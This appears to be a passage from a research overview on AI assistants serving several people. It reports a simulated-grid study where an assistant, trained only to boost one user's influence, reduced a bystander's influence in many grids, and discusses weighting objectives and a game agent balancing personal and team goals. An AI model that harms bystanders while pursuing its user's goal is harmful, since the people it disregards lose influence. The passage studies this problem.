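*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can harm one person just by helping another. In its simulated grids, an assistant moves boxes to increase a user's influence over the future while a bystander tries to reach goals of their own. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than they would have had alongside a reference assistant that was not trying to help the user. The training objective did not include the bystander, so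 it did not penalise the assistant for reducing their influence.

A designer could account for both people by maximising $J_1+\lambda J_2$, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ measure how well the agent serves the first and second person. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second person counts, from not at all at $\lambda=0$ to as much as the first at $\lambda=1$. Someone has to choose $\lambda$ before training can find the best agent for that value.

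The same choice arises between a player's own goals and the team's. Gao and colleagues built a version of their agent that helps with the player's personal goals only while it estimates that the team's position is above a threshold, and otherwise focuses on winning. They say the threshold should depend on how much the player cares about personal goals and about winning. In their tests the player was the only human on the team, so no other person lost a match because the agent was helping someone else with personal goals.
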